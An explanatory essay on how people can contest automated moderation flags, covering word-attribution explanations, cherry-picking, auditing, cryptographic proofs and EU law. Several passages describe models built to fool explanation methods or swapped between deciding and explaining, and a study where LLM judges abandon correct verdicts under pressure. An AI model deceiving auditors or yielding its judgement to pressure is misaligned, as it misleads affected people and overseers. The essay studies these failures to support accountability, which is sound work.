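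Other defences try to make the altered inputs more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer mention one that works only if experts write constraints by hand. They also mention research on manipulated image explanations, which found that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject. These methods are impractical for someone with one flagged post, but an auditor could use them to check the classifier on behalf of everyone it affects.

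### Choosing among honest explanations

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who rejects Alice's loan application. He tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned up to €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but he doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the second explanation. Dishonest platforms may be rare, but every platform has to choose settings.

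They define cherry-picking relative to a procedure that specifies the models, the explanation methods and a rule for ranking the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if the procedure could have produced it but the rule doesn't rank it first. This definition doesn't require intent, so a second-best explanation returned because of a software error would also count.

A provider can get round the definition by choosing the rule for ranking explanations after seeing the results. In another of their examples, the explanation that changes the fewest details changes an applicant's income and gender. The lender doesn't want to mention gender, so it says it ranks explanations by overall distance instead, which is a standard choice. An explanation that changes her income, age and type of employment then comes first, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the one that changes income and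 gender.

Hinns and colleagues found such choices very hard to detect, even with full access to the procedure. On the usual measures of quality, honest explanations differed more from one another than from cherry-picked ones. Their experiments covered counterfactuals rather than highlighted words, but the forum comparison for the choir post exploits the same freedom to choose. They also warn that reproducing an explanation doesn't rule out cherry-picking. Anyone who reran the forum comparison would get 0.07 and 0.27 again, which would confirm the arithmetic but not the reason for choosing that comparison.

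To prove deception, the author must therefore show that the marks don't come from the stated method or that the model behaves differently when someone is explaining it. Proving cherry-picking instead requires knowing which other explanations were available and which rule the platform had adopted before it saw them.

### What one recipient or a group can check

The choir singer can check very little from a single explanation. If the platform discloses its scores, she can check whether they add up. In the forum comparison they do. If the remaining words in those posts contribute nothing, an average forum post scores 0.41, and 0.41 + 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.75. The only clue is the starting point, because an ordinary post in this forum scores about four times as much as an empty one.

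She could pool her explanation with other people's. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and its explanation. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within a region of similar cases, so the auditor needs other cases from that region to check it. If the explanation covers only posts about gay choirs, and one post in ten million is about a gay choir, a group that collects a million random posts will probably not find another one to compare.

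They prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest region. One auditing procedure succeeds with a number of cases on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here λ is the share of cases in the smallest region, γ is the error rate at which a local rule counts as bad, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the margins of error allowed in the audit. If λ is one in a thousand and the other three are each 0.1, this comes to about ten million cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

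Regions can be far smaller than that. In one artificial example, a simple linear explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion.

The result has limits that help a complainant. It shows only that some classifiers and explanations defeat any such auditor, and it doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no clear region. More importantly, it assumes the auditor can't choose which cases to examine. If the singer can choose what to submit, she can replace "gay" with "church" and see the flag disappear, since the edited post scores 0.40. One well-chosen test like this can reveal more than a million random posts. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. They also stress that even a successful audit would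 establish only that the explanations match the model locally, and that the explanations could still mislead in other ways.

### Fixing the method in advance

Because cherry-picking is hard to detect, Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures that give the provider fewer choices. For highlights, the platform would publish its method, comparison data, cut-off and tie-breaking rule before making decisions. It would also have to fix the starting number for any random sampling. Otherwise, it could rerun the method until a convenient word ranked first.

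This takes little effort, and it stops the platform from choosing a comparison for each complaint. A platform that knows its classifier's weakness could still adopt a convenient rule for every post, but a general rule is harder to exploit. If the platform always compares a post with others in the same forum, it hides the role of "gay" in a gay singers' forum but reveals it elsewhere. In a cookery forum where 1% of posts contain that word, its score would be about 0.35, and the platform would have to mark it.

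A fixed method will sometimes suit a text badly, and the platform then can't replace it with a better one. It could still publish a second explanation alongside the one it promised. Letting someone independent choose the method would further reduce the conflict of interest.

### Independent recomputation and model records

An outsider who runs the published method on the same text and model can catch a platform that moved the mark by hand. This is easy for the choir post, which is short enough for its Shapley values to be calculated exactly. For longer texts the values are usually estimates, so a dishonest platform can blame any difference on chance.

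*Verified SHAP* (2026) offers a way to settle such disagreements for some neural networks. It uses verification software to calculate exact Shapley values, or to prove upper and lower limits when the full calculation would take too long. If the platform reports 0.07 for a word and the proven range is 0.30 to 0.38, the platform's figure is wrong. The paper calls its results "ground-truth" explanations, but they only establish what the Shapley formula gives for a chosen comparison, so the exact value of "gay" is still 0.35 with one comparison and 0.07 with the other.

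The outsider also needs the model that made the decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes how secrecy lets a dishonest owner use one model to decide and another to explain, swap models for particular inputs, or change the model after an audit. To make honest recomputation possible months later, a platform has to keep every version of the model, the exact text and the settings, and record which version handled each post. But these records prove little about the platform's honesty if it alone controls them, since it can enter whatever it likes.

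### Proof that the platform ran the method

Yadav and colleagues use cryptography to let a user check an explanation without seeing the model. Applied to a flagged post, their system would work like this:

1. Before any posts arrive, the platform publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It can commit to the settings of the explanation method in the same way.
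2. When the user asks for an explanation, she supplies a random number. The system combines it with one that the platform fixed earlier, so neither side can choose which altered inputs LIME tries.
3. The platform returns the decision, the LIME scores and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that shows the calculation was carried out correctly on the committed model and reveals nothing else about the weights.
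4. The user's software checks the proof.

The paper measures the costs for ordinary LIME and for BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there.

| Cost | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

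The user's share of the work is trivial. The platform's share is manageable if it produces proofs only for disputed decisions. At 1.17 minutes per proof, 10,000 disputes a day would occupy about eight servers like the one in the experiment, each producing one proof at a time. But those figures are for neural networks with two layers of 16 units and at most 23 input features. Converting the networks to a form that the proof software accepts also lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. BERT is much larger, so the experiment doesn't show that the platform's work would be manageable for a text classifier.

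A valid proof rules out edited scores and a secretly substituted model, but Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a model trained to look innocent. Slack and colleagues' racist classifiers would pass, because LIME gives them innocent-looking scores even when it is run correctly. Preventing this would take a further proof about how the owner trained the model. Other researchers have studied such proofs, but ExpProof doesn't include one.

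The proof also does not make LIME's explanation a good description of the model. For the earlier post with "kill" and "slay", a platform could prove that it had correctly calculated LIME's score of 0.16 for each word, and the author would still not know that she had to contest both.

Yadav and colleagues call their work necessary for fully trustworthy explanations. It seems necessary only where the model must stay secret from everyone outside the company. If an independent examiner is allowed to run the model, she can recompute the scores without cryptography and also try replacing "gay" with "church".

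## What an objection proves and what can overturn a decision

Suppose an examiner confirms that the platform's word scores are accurate and that its classifier wrongly treats "gay" as a sign of a threat. A flag from this classifier may still be right. The post "I will kill my gay neighbour tonight" scores 0.75, the same as the choir singer's, but would score only 0.40 without "gay". The flag is correct because the post is a threat, even though it depends on a word that should not have affected the score.

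Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations can reveal an error near a case but can't show that the decision on the case itself was wrong. They describe three other kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision.

### What makes a decision wrong

Their definitions separate the truth about a case from what the available information supports. In the table, y is 1 if the post really is a threat and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the true probability that a post with text x is a threat, and τ is the platform's threshold. The platform doesn't know p, so it applies the classifier's estimate, p̂, to the text it has on file, x̃, which may contain mistakes.

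| Decision | Definition |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 |

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). Suppose 70% of people who post "You're dead tomorrow" mean it as a threat and the rest are teasing friends about a video game. With a threshold of 0.50, flagging all of them is epistemically correct, because nobody could do better from the text alone, but it is normatively incorrect for the people who were teasing. If only 2% of people who post the words in the audition post mean a threat, flagging it is epistemically incorrect, even in the rare case where the author did mean one.

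Two weaker findings concern similar texts. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the classifier makes an epistemically incorrect decision on at least one text within a small distance ε of the original. The classifier is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimated probability is wrong for at least one such text, whether or not the error changes a decision. Most classifiers have errors somewhere near most texts, so neither finding is strong evidence about a particular flag.

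### Why an odd explanation proves only a nearby error

When an explanation looks odd, it is usually because it conflicts with a rule of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such rules and generously assume that each is correct.

One rule is that similar cases deserve the same decision. A counterfactual explanation can conflict with it by presenting a similar case that gets a different decision. If the rule holds for a text x and its counterfactual x_c, and they are less than ε apart, then

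d(x) = d(x_c), but d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x_c)

If nearly identical cases deserve the same decision, a classifier that decides two of them differently must be wrong about one, but the explanation doesn't show which. In an example from a credit dataset, a model rejected someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382. That is absurd, but the mistake may be the acceptance. Similarly, if a classifier flags "I will kill him tomorrow" and clears the same sentence with an exclamation mark, the inconsistency is a fault in the classifier, but it doesn't help the author of the flagged version contest the decision. The rule is also less reliable for text than for loan amounts, since "I will kill it" and "I will kill him" differ by one word and deserve different decisions.

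Another rule is that a feature should push the result in one direction only. Suppose an author believes that "please" should never make a post more threatening, but LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies, gives it a score of +0.10. The classifier is somewhere inaccurate if

average squared error of LIME's model < variance of (w × presence of the word)

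where w is the word's score and presence is 1 or 0. If "please" appears in half of the copies, the right-hand side is w²/4, or 0.0025. LIME's model must therefore typically be within about 0.05 of the classifier's output, and a highlight doesn't show how well it fits. The theorem also requires every copy to count as nearby. LIME removes words at random, so the error might occur only on a fragment such as "please tomorrow", which nobody would post.

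Even a genuine conflict of this kind may not change any decisions. In a counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues, the true probability is 0.6 and rises with the feature, while the model's estimate is 0.8 and falls with it. Both are above the 0.5 threshold for this person and everyone nearby, so all the decisions are right. Such rules also depend on the rest of the text. Adding "at the audition" makes "I will kill it" less threatening but "I will kill him" more specific.

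The remaining rule is that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. An explanation from Anchors gives a condition B, such as containing "kill", under which the classifier's decision stays the same in a share 1 − δ of nearby texts. Suppose people know that texts meeting another condition, A, deserve the opposite decision. The classifier must decide at least one nearby text wrongly if

P(A and B) > δ

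For example, suppose the model flags 95% of the nearby texts that contain "kill", and 10% of all nearby texts contain "kill" but are plainly about a performance. The unflagged texts containing "kill" are too few to include all the performance texts, so the model flags some harmless ones.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this, too, leaves the individual decision open. But their counterexample works only because the person's value is 0.55 and the rule covers values below 0.5. If a correct rule did cover that person's case, the decision would be wrong. The woman who wrote the audition post claims to have such a rule when she says that nobody who talks about "killing it" at an audition is making a threat. If that's true, she should win. Her argument depends on this rule about English, which she could have used without seeing a highlight, although the mark on "kill" helped her find the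 right thing to argue about.

### Evidence about the decision itself

Developers make many choices that have little to do with the right answer, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce classifiers that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular text. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. If a platform trains several such classifiers and runs a post through all of them, then

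share of classifiers that are wrong ≥ the smaller of (share that flag, share that don't)

Suppose seven out of ten classifiers flag the audition post as a threat. Three are wrong if it is a threat and seven are wrong if it isn't, so at least 30% are wrong. Classifiers can disagree like this even when one of them gives a high score. The platform's classifier gives the post 0.80, but another that had learned the idiom might give it 0.10. Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to report this disagreement to the people affected, and to pick the classifiers at random without looking at the person's case.

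They treat disagreement between classifiers as a ground for reversal, which seems too strong. The bound can never exceed 50%, and it applies to the group of classifiers, so the one that flagged the post may well be among those that got it right. Disagreement is better evidence that the outcome depended on luck than that it was wrong. Whether this is enough to justify reversal depends on who should get the benefit of the doubt. A platform that claims to remove only clear threats should restore a post on which its classifiers split seven to three, while a school screening messages for threats to pupils might reasonably keep the flag until someone has looked into it. Unanimity doesn't prove much either. Ten classifiers trained on the same biased data could all learn to count the word "gay" against a post, and the bound would be zero even if they were all wrong.

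Wrong input is easier to argue from. The decision is epistemically contestable if the model itself is right and the corrected text gets a different result:

d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃)

The institution relies on its model, so it can hardly deny that the model is right. Suppose a plumber's handwritten letter says "I will bill you tomorrow" and a scanner reads "bill" as "kill". In this invented example, the model scores the scanned text 0.90 and the original text 0.20. A highlight on "kill" would expose the mistake at once, because the plumber never wrote that word.

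If the scanner had instead skipped a line that made the letter harmless, no highlight could reveal the omission. The platform should therefore show people the whole text that the classifier received. This would also reveal if a service had scored only the first 501 characters, as Perspective API did. Huang and Grote recommend the same remedy for Aisha, a mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because its record of her debts is out of date. A counterfactual about her debts would alert her to the error, but she might be given one about something else, and letting her check her record would be simpler.

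A platform can mishandle a quotation before or during classification. For example, someone reporting harassment might post 'He wrote, "I will kill you tomorrow."' If the platform's software removes "He wrote" and the quotation marks before scoring, the classifier receives the wrong input, and rerunning it on the full text may settle the matter. If the classifier receives the full text and still treats the threat as the poster's own words, the poster has to show that the classifier misjudged it.

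Overruling evidence comes from outside the input altogether. If X is the information the model uses and E is something further, E overrules the decision when

d_X(x) ≠ d_X,E(x, e)

The person who wrote the audition post could send the platform her invitation to the audition. A student whose essay a detector flags as AI-written could produce her drafts and the document's version history, and it would then hardly matter which words the detector had marked. Both can accept that the decision was reasonable based on the text alone and argue that it is no longer reasonable given the new evidence, without having to find a fault in the classifier.

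Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof assumes that the decision maker weighs all the evidence perfectly. In a dispute, people choose what to send, and someone who really threatened a rival at an audition may also have an invitation. The platform has to consider how often guilty authors could produce the same document. No classifier can estimate that for every document someone might send, so the affected person has to explain why her evidence matters.

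### When a bad reason is enough

All these definitions measure a decision against the decision maker's own aims. If a platform wants to remove anything that might alarm an advertiser, y could be 1 for the audition post, and the flag would be correct by definition. The post's author would then have to challenge the aim itself, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. They also assume that both parties want correct decisions, and they acknowledge that in a hostile dispute it is unclear who should supply the evidence or mediate.

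Their framework fits loans better than language in another respect. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but whether a sarcastic comment is "toxic" depends partly on whose judgement the platform adopts. Two people can agree about everything the commenter wrote and meant and still disagree about the label, y.

They also set discrimination aside, and in such cases an objection to a word can be much more powerful. Suppose the platform's rules forbid treating words for sexual orientation as evidence of a threat. The singer who posted "My gay choir will kill it tonight" then needs to prove only that the flag depended on "gay", not that her post is harmless. Removing the word lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.40, which proves that the flag depended on it. Huang and Grote similarly think that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be a sufficient basis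 for a challenge.

They would let people use such a counterfactual even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience or if he had been white. Even if the employer mentions only the missing year, Kenji should still be able to complain about the role of race.

Winning this argument may not change the outcome. The person who threatened his gay neighbour can prove the same breach as the singer, using the same numbers. The platform would have to cancel the flag and decide again without relying on the word "gay", but any sensible moderator would flag the post again.

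A rule may also require the decision maker to consider something. If the platform has promised to consider the setting of a remark, the omitted-word objection succeeds when changing the setting never affects the result. In the toy case, "at the audition" lowers the score by 0.10, so the platform could claim it kept its promise. The author would have to argue that such a small effect doesn't count as considering the setting, which is a dispute about what the rule means.

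How much an objection has to prove also depends on whether it seeks a review or a reversal. Huang and Grote call the standard for justifying a review the triggering standard, and the standard for justifying a reversal the overturn standard. They adopt the triggering standard, which is lower, and ask for a serious possibility of error. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Freiesleben and colleagues. For example, an explanation that oddly highlights a full stop can't establish that a flag was wrong, but it can be a good reason for a moderator to read the post.

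### What a few what-if queries can find

Both papers propose letting affected people run the model on inputs of their choice, a limited number of times. Huang and Grote explain that the limit protects privacy, because someone with enough of the model's outputs could reconstruct it or infer sensitive information.

A small allowance of queries can run out quickly. Huang and Grote describe a possible case in which an applicant would have got an interview if both her race and her gender were changed, but not if only one were. A text with n suspect words has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try, which is 7 for three words and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote suggest testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries across different kinds of suspicion. With text, replacing all the suspect words in a single query can also help. If each word can only raise the score and the post is still flagged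 after they are all replaced, replacing fewer of them won't remove the flag either.

Queries help less when the affected person doesn't know what to suspect. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the result would have been different if he weren't vegan. Diet is reasonable to consider, since vegan food tends to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case means too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, he has good reason to think he is in the other 5%. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

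In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is overruling evidence. He learned from the counterfactual which evidence to send, much as whoever wrote the audition post can learn from the mark on "kill" to explain the theatre slang.

Huang and Grote propose that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help people choose their queries. They admit that this costs money. They also warn that privileged people will find it easier than others to game a model.

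### Systems in which an objection changes the output

So far, a person has had to persuade another person, but some researchers want the system itself to respond to an objection. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish challenges to an output, to the reasoning that led to it, and to the model as a whole. They argue that word scores support only challenges to an output, because they show which words mattered but not how the classifier used them. Suppose a lender's program refuses people who have had career breaks. An applicant who knows that her break counted against her can object to that. If she can also see the rule that any break ends "continuous employment", she can make the stronger objection that parental leave shouldn't count as a break.

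They also want systems to be able to correct themselves after a successful challenge. One of their examples is FIND, a 2020 method that shows users word clouds for the parts of a text classifier. Users can disable a part that looks biased, and further training then adjusts the classifier to work without it. This can reduce bias in later decisions, but someone still has to reopen the earlier ones.

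In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) model an appeal as a formal dialogue. The institution gives a reason, the affected person disputes it, and they take turns until one of them has no strong enough reply. The permitted objections can include factual errors, a rule wrongly applied, different treatment of a similar case, and treating one thing as another. The person who wrote the audition post could raise the last of these, objecting that the platform treated an idiom as a statement of intent. The scheme ranks a bare assertion as the weakest kind of argument and an observed fact as generally the strongest. The rest of the ranking depends on the institution's context, so the scheme structures the dispute but doesn't settle whether the idiom outweighs the word "kill". The paper is a proposal and reports no trial with real appeals.

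Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a working system for judging whether claims are true. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then calculates the result. If the claim starts at v₀, the combined support is s and the combined attack is a, its final strength is

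v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if s is greater than a

v₀ − v₀(a − s) otherwise

Two arguments on the same side, with strengths v₁ and v₂, have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂). The same formulas apply when one argument attacks another.

Suppose such a system judges the claim "this post is a threat", which starts at 0.50. The supporting argument, that the author says she will kill, has a strength of 0.80. The attacking argument, that performers say "kill it" to mean "do well", has a strength of 0.60. The table shows how different objections would affect the judgment.

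| Change | Support | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Raise the argument about performers to 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Add the audition invitation as another attack, at 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Attack the supporting argument itself, at 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.50, two of the changes clear the post and one produces a tie. Freedman and colleagues describe a claim as true if its strength is above 0.5, but *MArgE* (2025), which extends their method to several language models, summarises the method as also accepting a claim at exactly 0.5. Under that version, the tie would go against the post's author.

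On claims about common misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine, Freedman and colleagues report that their method is about as accurate as simply asking the language models, with or without step-by-step reasoning. So making the arguments open to challenge doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much on such claims. The researchers analysed contestability by proving properties of the formula. These properties guarantee that certain changes affect the result, but not that the changes make it more accurate. Someone who posted a real threat could also raise the argument about performers to 0.90, so a reviewer has to decide which changes to allow.

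The paper's example also shows how much can depend on the starting value. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model gave 0.85 to the supporting argument that the works had been controversial and 0.70 to an attack based on missing records. The reported result was 0.75, which implies a starting value of about 0.71 under the formula. A critic might reasonably say that controversy is poor evidence of a ban and cut the support to 0.60. The result would fall to about 0.64, but the system would still call the claim true, so she would also have to contest the starting value to overturn the decision.

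The arguments are faithful in the sense that the formula uses them and nothing else. But the language model chose the arguments and their strengths, and nobody can see why. Select-then-predict models have a similar problem, because the selector may make the decision before the visible part of the process begins.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) sets a higher standard, calling a method globally contestable if a correction made in one case can improve the results in others. If the platform accepted that "kill it" is usually harmless near a word like "audition", other performers should get fewer wrong flags. Testing the correction on their posts would also help show whether it suited only the person who complained.

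An ordinary language model will often change its answer when someone objects. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested this in nine models that judged texts for toxicity, safety and signs of AI authorship, among other things. Repeating a question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Pressure had a much larger effect. The table shows the average percentage of yes-or-no verdicts that changed on two of the tasks.

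| Pressure on the model | Toxicity | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 18.8 | 41.2 |
| A false claim that other reviewers disagreed | 25.1 | 70.7 |
| Another language model adapting its arguments | 68.6 | 77.4 |

Where correct labels were available, the changes made the verdicts less accurate far more often than they improved them. The researchers chose texts on which the models were likely to be uncertain, so ordinary complaints might change fewer verdicts. They also didn't test the effect of genuine new evidence, such as a student's drafts. But a platform that let authors argue directly with its model would probably reward persistence, including from people whose posts it had flagged correctly.

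Among measures that need little compute, the strength of the models' initial agreement best predicted which verdicts would change under pressure. A platform could therefore run a disputed post through several models and, if they disagree, send it to a moderator with the author's evidence.

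## What the law requires of an explanation

A platform could run a disputed post through several models and pass it to a moderator. Whether it must do this, or explain its decision at all, depends on which country's law applies, what the post's author lost and whether a person took part in the decision. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with loans, jobs and removed content in mind, and none mentions highlighted words.

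### Legal reasons and attributions

In law, a reason connects a fact to a rule. If the platform bans threats of violence, its reason for removing the audition post would be that the author threatened to hurt someone. The fact has to be true, and the rule has to permit the platform to act on it. An attribution score only measures how much a word influenced the model's output. "Kill" raised the toy score by 0.70, but that doesn't make the use of a common verb a permitted ground for removing a post.

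A word can influence a decision without being a legal reason for it. In the post about the gay choir, "gay" raised the threat score, although no sensible rule makes it a ground for removal. A valid reason can also be an incomplete account of the decision. If the platform removes the post about killing a gay neighbour because it is a threat, that valid reason omits the word that pushed the score high enough for removal.

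Some laws require a ground that supports the decision, and others require an accurate account of what produced it. Highlights can help give that account, but a person still has to supply the ground by naming the rule and explaining how the text breaks it.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 22 also generally forbids basing these decisions on sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation.

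One removed post will rarely have a significant enough effect. Closing the account through which a singer sells her tickets might.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, deals with cases where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

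The Court held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the borrower no explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

The same gap can arise with text. A newspaper that uses another company's toxicity scores can explain its threshold but not the scores. After SCHUFA, the scoring company may have to explain them if the newspaper relies heavily on them and the consequences are serious enough.

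Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK, a customer, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent also made her credit standing look very good, contradicting the assessment.

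A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different test, under which CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The explanation's main purpose is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision. According to the Court's press release, reproduced in Lawyers Week's *CJEU, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, she must also be able to understand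 which of her personal data the company used. The Court also suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

A list of marked words would probably fail this test on its own. A mark on "kill" doesn't show the threshold or the effect of "at the audition". The phrase "actually applied" also rules out a highlight that is plausible but unfaithful. If the singer must be able to understand which of her data counted, the platform can't mark "kill" in the choir post and leave out "gay". The platform would come much closer to passing if it told her that the post scored 0.75, that the threshold is 0.50, and that the score would have been 0.40 without "gay". But the duty lets the platform choose the example, so it could tell her about "kill" instead.

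Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal to explain. The Court requires a company that relies on them to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

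Freiesleben and colleagues argue that certain kinds of evidence should reverse a decision, and that EU law already gives people some rights to them. This is clearest when the input was wrong. Article 15 entitles the plumber whose "bill" became "kill" to a copy of his data, and he can then have it corrected. The right to give a point of view lets the woman who wrote the audition post send her invitation. It is harder to find a right to learn how other, equally accurate classifiers would have decided, because neither article mentions models that the company didn't use.

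### When a human review counts

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions, so a company can avoid it by having a person decide. Regulators and judges then have to determine whether that person made the decision or just approved the model's output.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to PPC Land, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 when it flagged possible fraud or when their ratings fell too low, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Uber has appealed. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson who said the company's policies include human reviews.

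CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", although the fine is often taken as a warning about weak review. An earlier case is a better example of weak review. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber had pointed to the humans in its process, but the judges found their reviews to be only a symbolic act. The judges also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions.

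A real review requires someone who understands the automated system and can overrule it. According to advice on Article 22 published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024), the official handling a case should know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. A law firm's commentary in the National Law Review adds that the reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation.

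A moderator who confirms the flag on the audition post because "kill" is highlighted adds nothing to the classifier's decision. To review that decision properly, she would need to know that the classifier gives "kill" the same weight in every sentence, read the whole post, and be free to restore the post. The highlight helps her only if it accurately shows which words affected the classifier's decision.

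British law is now more permissive. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), companies in the UK can make automated decisions based on their legitimate interests if they inform people and offer a way to contest the result, including human review. The EU may move in a similar direction, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions.

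### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, so Article 86 doesn't help the person who wrote the audition post.

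The organisation using the system has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Dziennik.pl (2026), a Polish news site, points out that this gives no automatic right to source code or trade secrets, but that a stock phrase about a "statistical model" wouldn't be enough. Marked words in a rejected job application could indicate some of the main elements, but not whether the system rejected the applicant outright, ranked her below others or merely advised a recruiter.

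It is less clear when people can start to use this right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the full requirements for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and Dziennik.pl advises people to rely on other laws until then.

But Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement, separate from those requirements. The Commission's proposal for the delay covered sections of a different chapter, on classifying high-risk systems and the duties attached to them. If the adopted amendment follows that wording, the right to an explanation isn't postponed. An employer could still argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The GDPR is therefore the safer basis for an applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027, if a machine alone made the decision.

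Article 85 gives a broader but weaker right. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a supervisory authority, but the authority doesn't have to change the decision in the complainant's own case. Dziennik.pl warns people to keep track of their ordinary appeal deadlines in the meantime.

### Removed posts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act fits the audition post best, because it applies to restricted content however small the author's loss. Under Article 17, a service that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must generally send the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated means, and identify the legal or contractual ground. It must also explain why the content falls under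 that ground and how the user can seek redress.

Marking the word "kill" gives only part of the facts and leaves out the other information the law requires. A better statement would be: "Our automated system classified 'I will kill it' as a threat of violence, which our rules prohibit." The author can answer this directly by explaining what performers mean by the phrase.

This duty is less demanding than the GDPR's in one way. The platform has to disclose that it used a classifier, but Article 17 doesn't expressly require it to explain how the classifier weighed the words. An accurate statement about the threat to the gay neighbour therefore wouldn't give anyone a reason to look for the fault that also affects the choir singer.

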